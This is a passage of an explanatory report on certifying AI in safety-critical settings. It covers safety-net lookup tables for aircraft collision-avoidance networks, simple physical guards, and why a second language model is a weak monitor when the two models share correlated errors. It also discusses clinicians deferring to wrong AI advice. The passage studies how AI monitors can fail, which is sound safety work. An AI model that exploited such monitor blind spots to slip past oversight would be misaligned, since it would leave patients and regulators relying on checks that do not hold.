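Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. In heavy traffic, the backup could be forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could be longer-range cameras with a lower speed. Engineers would then have to assure the detector that chooses between them. The ordering tool could similarly apply different dose limits to newborns and adults, using the weight in the patient's record. Narrower limits would block more errors but would still have to allow doctors' legitimate choices.

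### Safety nets for aircraft collision avoidance

If a neural network's job is small enough, engineers can check its answer to every input and correct the wrong ones in advance. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried this in August 2026 for a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

The new generation of these systems, ACAS X, uses a table that lists the best advice for each situation. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte. A neural network can learn most of the table and take up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

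Christensen and colleagues trained networks on the table and then ran them on every situation in it. Wherever a network's advice differed from the table's, they stored the correct advice in a separate lookup table, the "safety net". When the system runs, it checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table on every listed situation, even if the network is poor, though a poorer network needs a larger safety net.

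They built one system for turning left or right and another for climbing or descending.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Size of each network | 3 hidden layers of 100 nodes | 5 hidden layers of 100 nodes |
| Situations checked | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Correct without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total memory, with the safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

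The safety nets hold roughly 7,500 and 810,000 corrections. Testing a network on its own training data is normally bad practice because the network may fail on cases it hasn't seen, but here the training data include every situation on the list.

The guarantee covers only the listed situations, and an aircraft in flight will usually be somewhere between them. The climbing system lists 65 relative altitudes from 8,000 feet below to 8,000 feet above, on average 250 feet apart, and rounds the real altitude to the nearest one. Earlier researchers proved agreement over continuous regions for a more restricted problem. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee in that way to future work.

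The two systems are also simplified versions of ACAS X. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, whereas the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. A full version would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with about 54,000 here, so the memory figures don't show how large a certified system would be. The guarantee is only that the system matches the table, so if the table contains bad advice, the system will reproduce it.

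These networks are tiny and do one job. The method needs a finite list of inputs and the right answer to each, and neither exists for a language model. With 40 possible characters, there are about 10³² possible 20-character strings, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than a quadrillion years to check them all. Nobody has a table of the right answers either, and a firm that had one could use it instead of the model.

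### Checking a speed and checking advice

Suppose a factory robot's arm must not move faster than 0.25 metres per second when someone is nearby. A sensor can measure how fast the joints turn, and a simple circuit can cut the power if the arm exceeds the limit. The circuit needs no information about what the robot is doing or why.

Engineers can test this guard by making the arm go too fast on purpose. At five seconds each, 3,000 trials take about four hours. If the guard works every time, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 0.1 per cent. The engineers can also inspect the circuit. This evidence still applies if the supplier replaces the AI model that controls the robot, because a speeding arm is the same fault whichever model caused it.

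In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez calls for protections of this kind for humanoid robots: zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake.

Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient, "You can wait until Monday to see a doctor." This is good advice for a mild cold but could be fatal for a heart attack. A guard can't block the sentence every time, because it is often correct. The guard has to judge from the conversation how ill the patient might be, which is the same task the chatbot has. Only a doctor or software with extensive medical knowledge could do that. The patient usually can't, even if the chatbot explains its reasoning.

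A second language model could act as the guard, but the firm would need evidence of how often it fails. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000 and the regulator allows one in a million. The guard can then miss at most one dangerous answer in 1,000. To show this, the firm has to test the guard on about 3,000 dangerous answers, and it has to catch them all. At one per 1,000 conversations, finding that many would take three million conversations, as many as the firm would need to test the chatbot without a guard. Doctors would have to read them to say which answers were dangerous.

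The firm could save time by writing dangerous answers itself to test the guard, but the guard might detect those more easily than the chatbot's real mistakes. When the supplier replaced the chatbot's model, the mistakes would change too, and the firm would have to test the guard again to certify it.

Adding a rule for each discovered mistake might not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all of the first system's faults but only about 1 per cent of the second's, so fixing every fault found would leave the second system almost as dangerous as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI models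 to be more like the second system.

The difficulty depends on the hazard more than on the industry. In medicine, ordinary software can check a maximum drug dose. But a robot could hand a knife to a toddler without breaking any speed limit, an example Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson use to argue that existing robot safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. Self-driving taxis in San Francisco have got in the way of emergency crews dozens of times, according to the city, and a collision guard wouldn't prevent that. A certificate based on a simple guard covers only the hazards the guard can measure, so the certifier has to look for others.

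### Two models with the same mistakes

The chatbot firm might hope to need less evidence by buying its guard from a different developer. If each model fails on one conversation in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one in a million. But if the failures are correlated, the chance that both models fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where p is each model's failure rate and ρ is the correlation, from 0 for none to 1 for identical failures. With a correlation of just 0.1, both models fail on about one conversation in 10,000, which is 100 times the regulator's limit. With a correlation of 0.5, they both fail on one in 2,000, and the guard has only halved the failure rate.

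Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for an integrator, who would want both models to be accurate.

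Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark others' answers, which is close to what a guard does. The markers scored less accurate models too highly, because they counted a wrong answer as correct when they had made the same mistake. An integrator may also be unable to tell which models should not be paired. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

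*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, they will all be wrong in the same direction even if none copied another. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how alike models look depends on what one expects independent models to do, and on which models and questions one compares. For example, many models may fail on the same question because it is hard.

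That matters to someone studying why models agree, but much less to a patient. If both models miss a heart attack because the symptoms are unusual, the guard has failed just as badly as if both had learned the same error from the same website.

A second copy of the same model is an even weaker safeguard. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Guardrails inside a model have a similar weakness because they rely on the same interpretation of the conversation as the answer they are supposed to check.

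Developers could try to make models that fail differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) says this is possible in theory but that standard training often doesn't achieve it without deliberate effort. A certifier would also want to know how well the effort had worked, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that two systems fail independently at very low rates. They still recommend diverse systems as an extra layer, since two are generally more reliable than one. Multiplying the two failure rates in a safety case would be a mistake, however, because it assumes the failures are independent.

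### People as guards

Human review seems the natural solution because a doctor has medical knowledge that a simple guard lacks, but it works only if the doctor disagrees with the model when the model is wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

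The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well they work with a real product. A real product should also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, which might make its users less watchful because they would rarely see it fail.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. According to the same review, people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, and explanations don't reliably help. Human review is therefore likely to be weakest on answers that no simple guard can check, which is where a firm most needs it.

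Experience helps, but inexperienced people may have the most reason to use the model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the improvement was much smaller.

People can also misjudge a situation even when they have accurate information. In 1989 an engine failed on a British Midland Boeing 737 and smoke entered the cabin. Based on their knowledge of earlier 737s, the pilots thought the smoke meant a fault in the right engine, so they shut it down. Several instruments showed that the left engine was the damaged one. The left engine later failed completely, and 47 people died in the crash.

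Doctors may be less likely to adopt a model's mistakes if they make their own diagnosis first. In the kidney trial, doctors gave their diagnosis before seeing GPT-5's, and wrong suggestions almost never changed a correct answer. But a doctor who has to decide before seeing the model's answer saves little time by using it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a model when they have training in using AI or when the software is designed for collaboration.

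The ordering tool's safety case must include an estimate of how often clinicians miss dangerous errors. If they miss half, the dose-limit guard can miss at most one in 50 for the two together to miss no more than one in 100. This calculation again assumes that the two miss errors independently. But the guard will stop a dose that is 1,000 times too high, which a clinician would probably notice anyway, and both may let through a dose that is twice what the doctor ordered. To improve the clinician's check, the tool could work back to the dose from the pump rate, the syringe's concentration and the patient's weight, then show it next to the doctor's original words. A clinician would more easily spot "0.2" beside an order for "0.1 micrograms" than a pump rate of 2.1 millilitres an hour that should be 1.05.

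### Replacing the general model with a small one

Adding guards, reviewers and tests takes a lot of work. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, warns that making generative AI safe for a riskier use may be more like building custom software than buying a program from a vendor. Alexander also warns that a use that worked in a prototype may turn out not to be viable. Alexander is even more cautious about letting such a model directly control medical treatment or, as Talk2Drive does, turn spoken instructions into a car's movements, and thinks this should require long preparatory work.

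A firm might do better to train a small model for a single job. Coldicutt and colleagues suggest investigating narrow AI and small models because they "may be easier to safely assure", but don't present evidence for this.

For the ordering tool, the small model would only have to find the drug, the amount and the unit in a typed order. The firm could choose the training data and so complete the stages of the AMLAS method that remain unfinished with a bought model. It would also control when the model changed. The firm would still need three million checked orders, because the tolerable error rate depends on the patients, not the model's size. But the results would apply for as long as the firm kept the model and the orders stayed much the same.

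The firm would lose the broad knowledge that makes general models useful. A small model trained on old orders might handle "mcg" and "µg" perfectly but fail on a drug that came out last month, an order that mixes French and English, or a note such as "same as yesterday but half". Large general models also did better than small specialised ones on several of the medical tests described earlier. The firm would also have to pay for all the training and maintenance itself.

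The firm could have the general model and the small model read each order separately, and the tool would send the order back to the doctor if they disagreed. Because the small model had learned mainly from hospital orders, its mistakes might overlap less with the general model's, though the firm would have to measure this. If the two disagreed on 2 per cent of 2,000 orders a day, doctors would have to clarify 40 a day, which a hospital group could probably manage. Both models might still fill in the same wrong unit when a doctor left it out, so the firm should have ordinary software reject any order without a unit before either model reads it.
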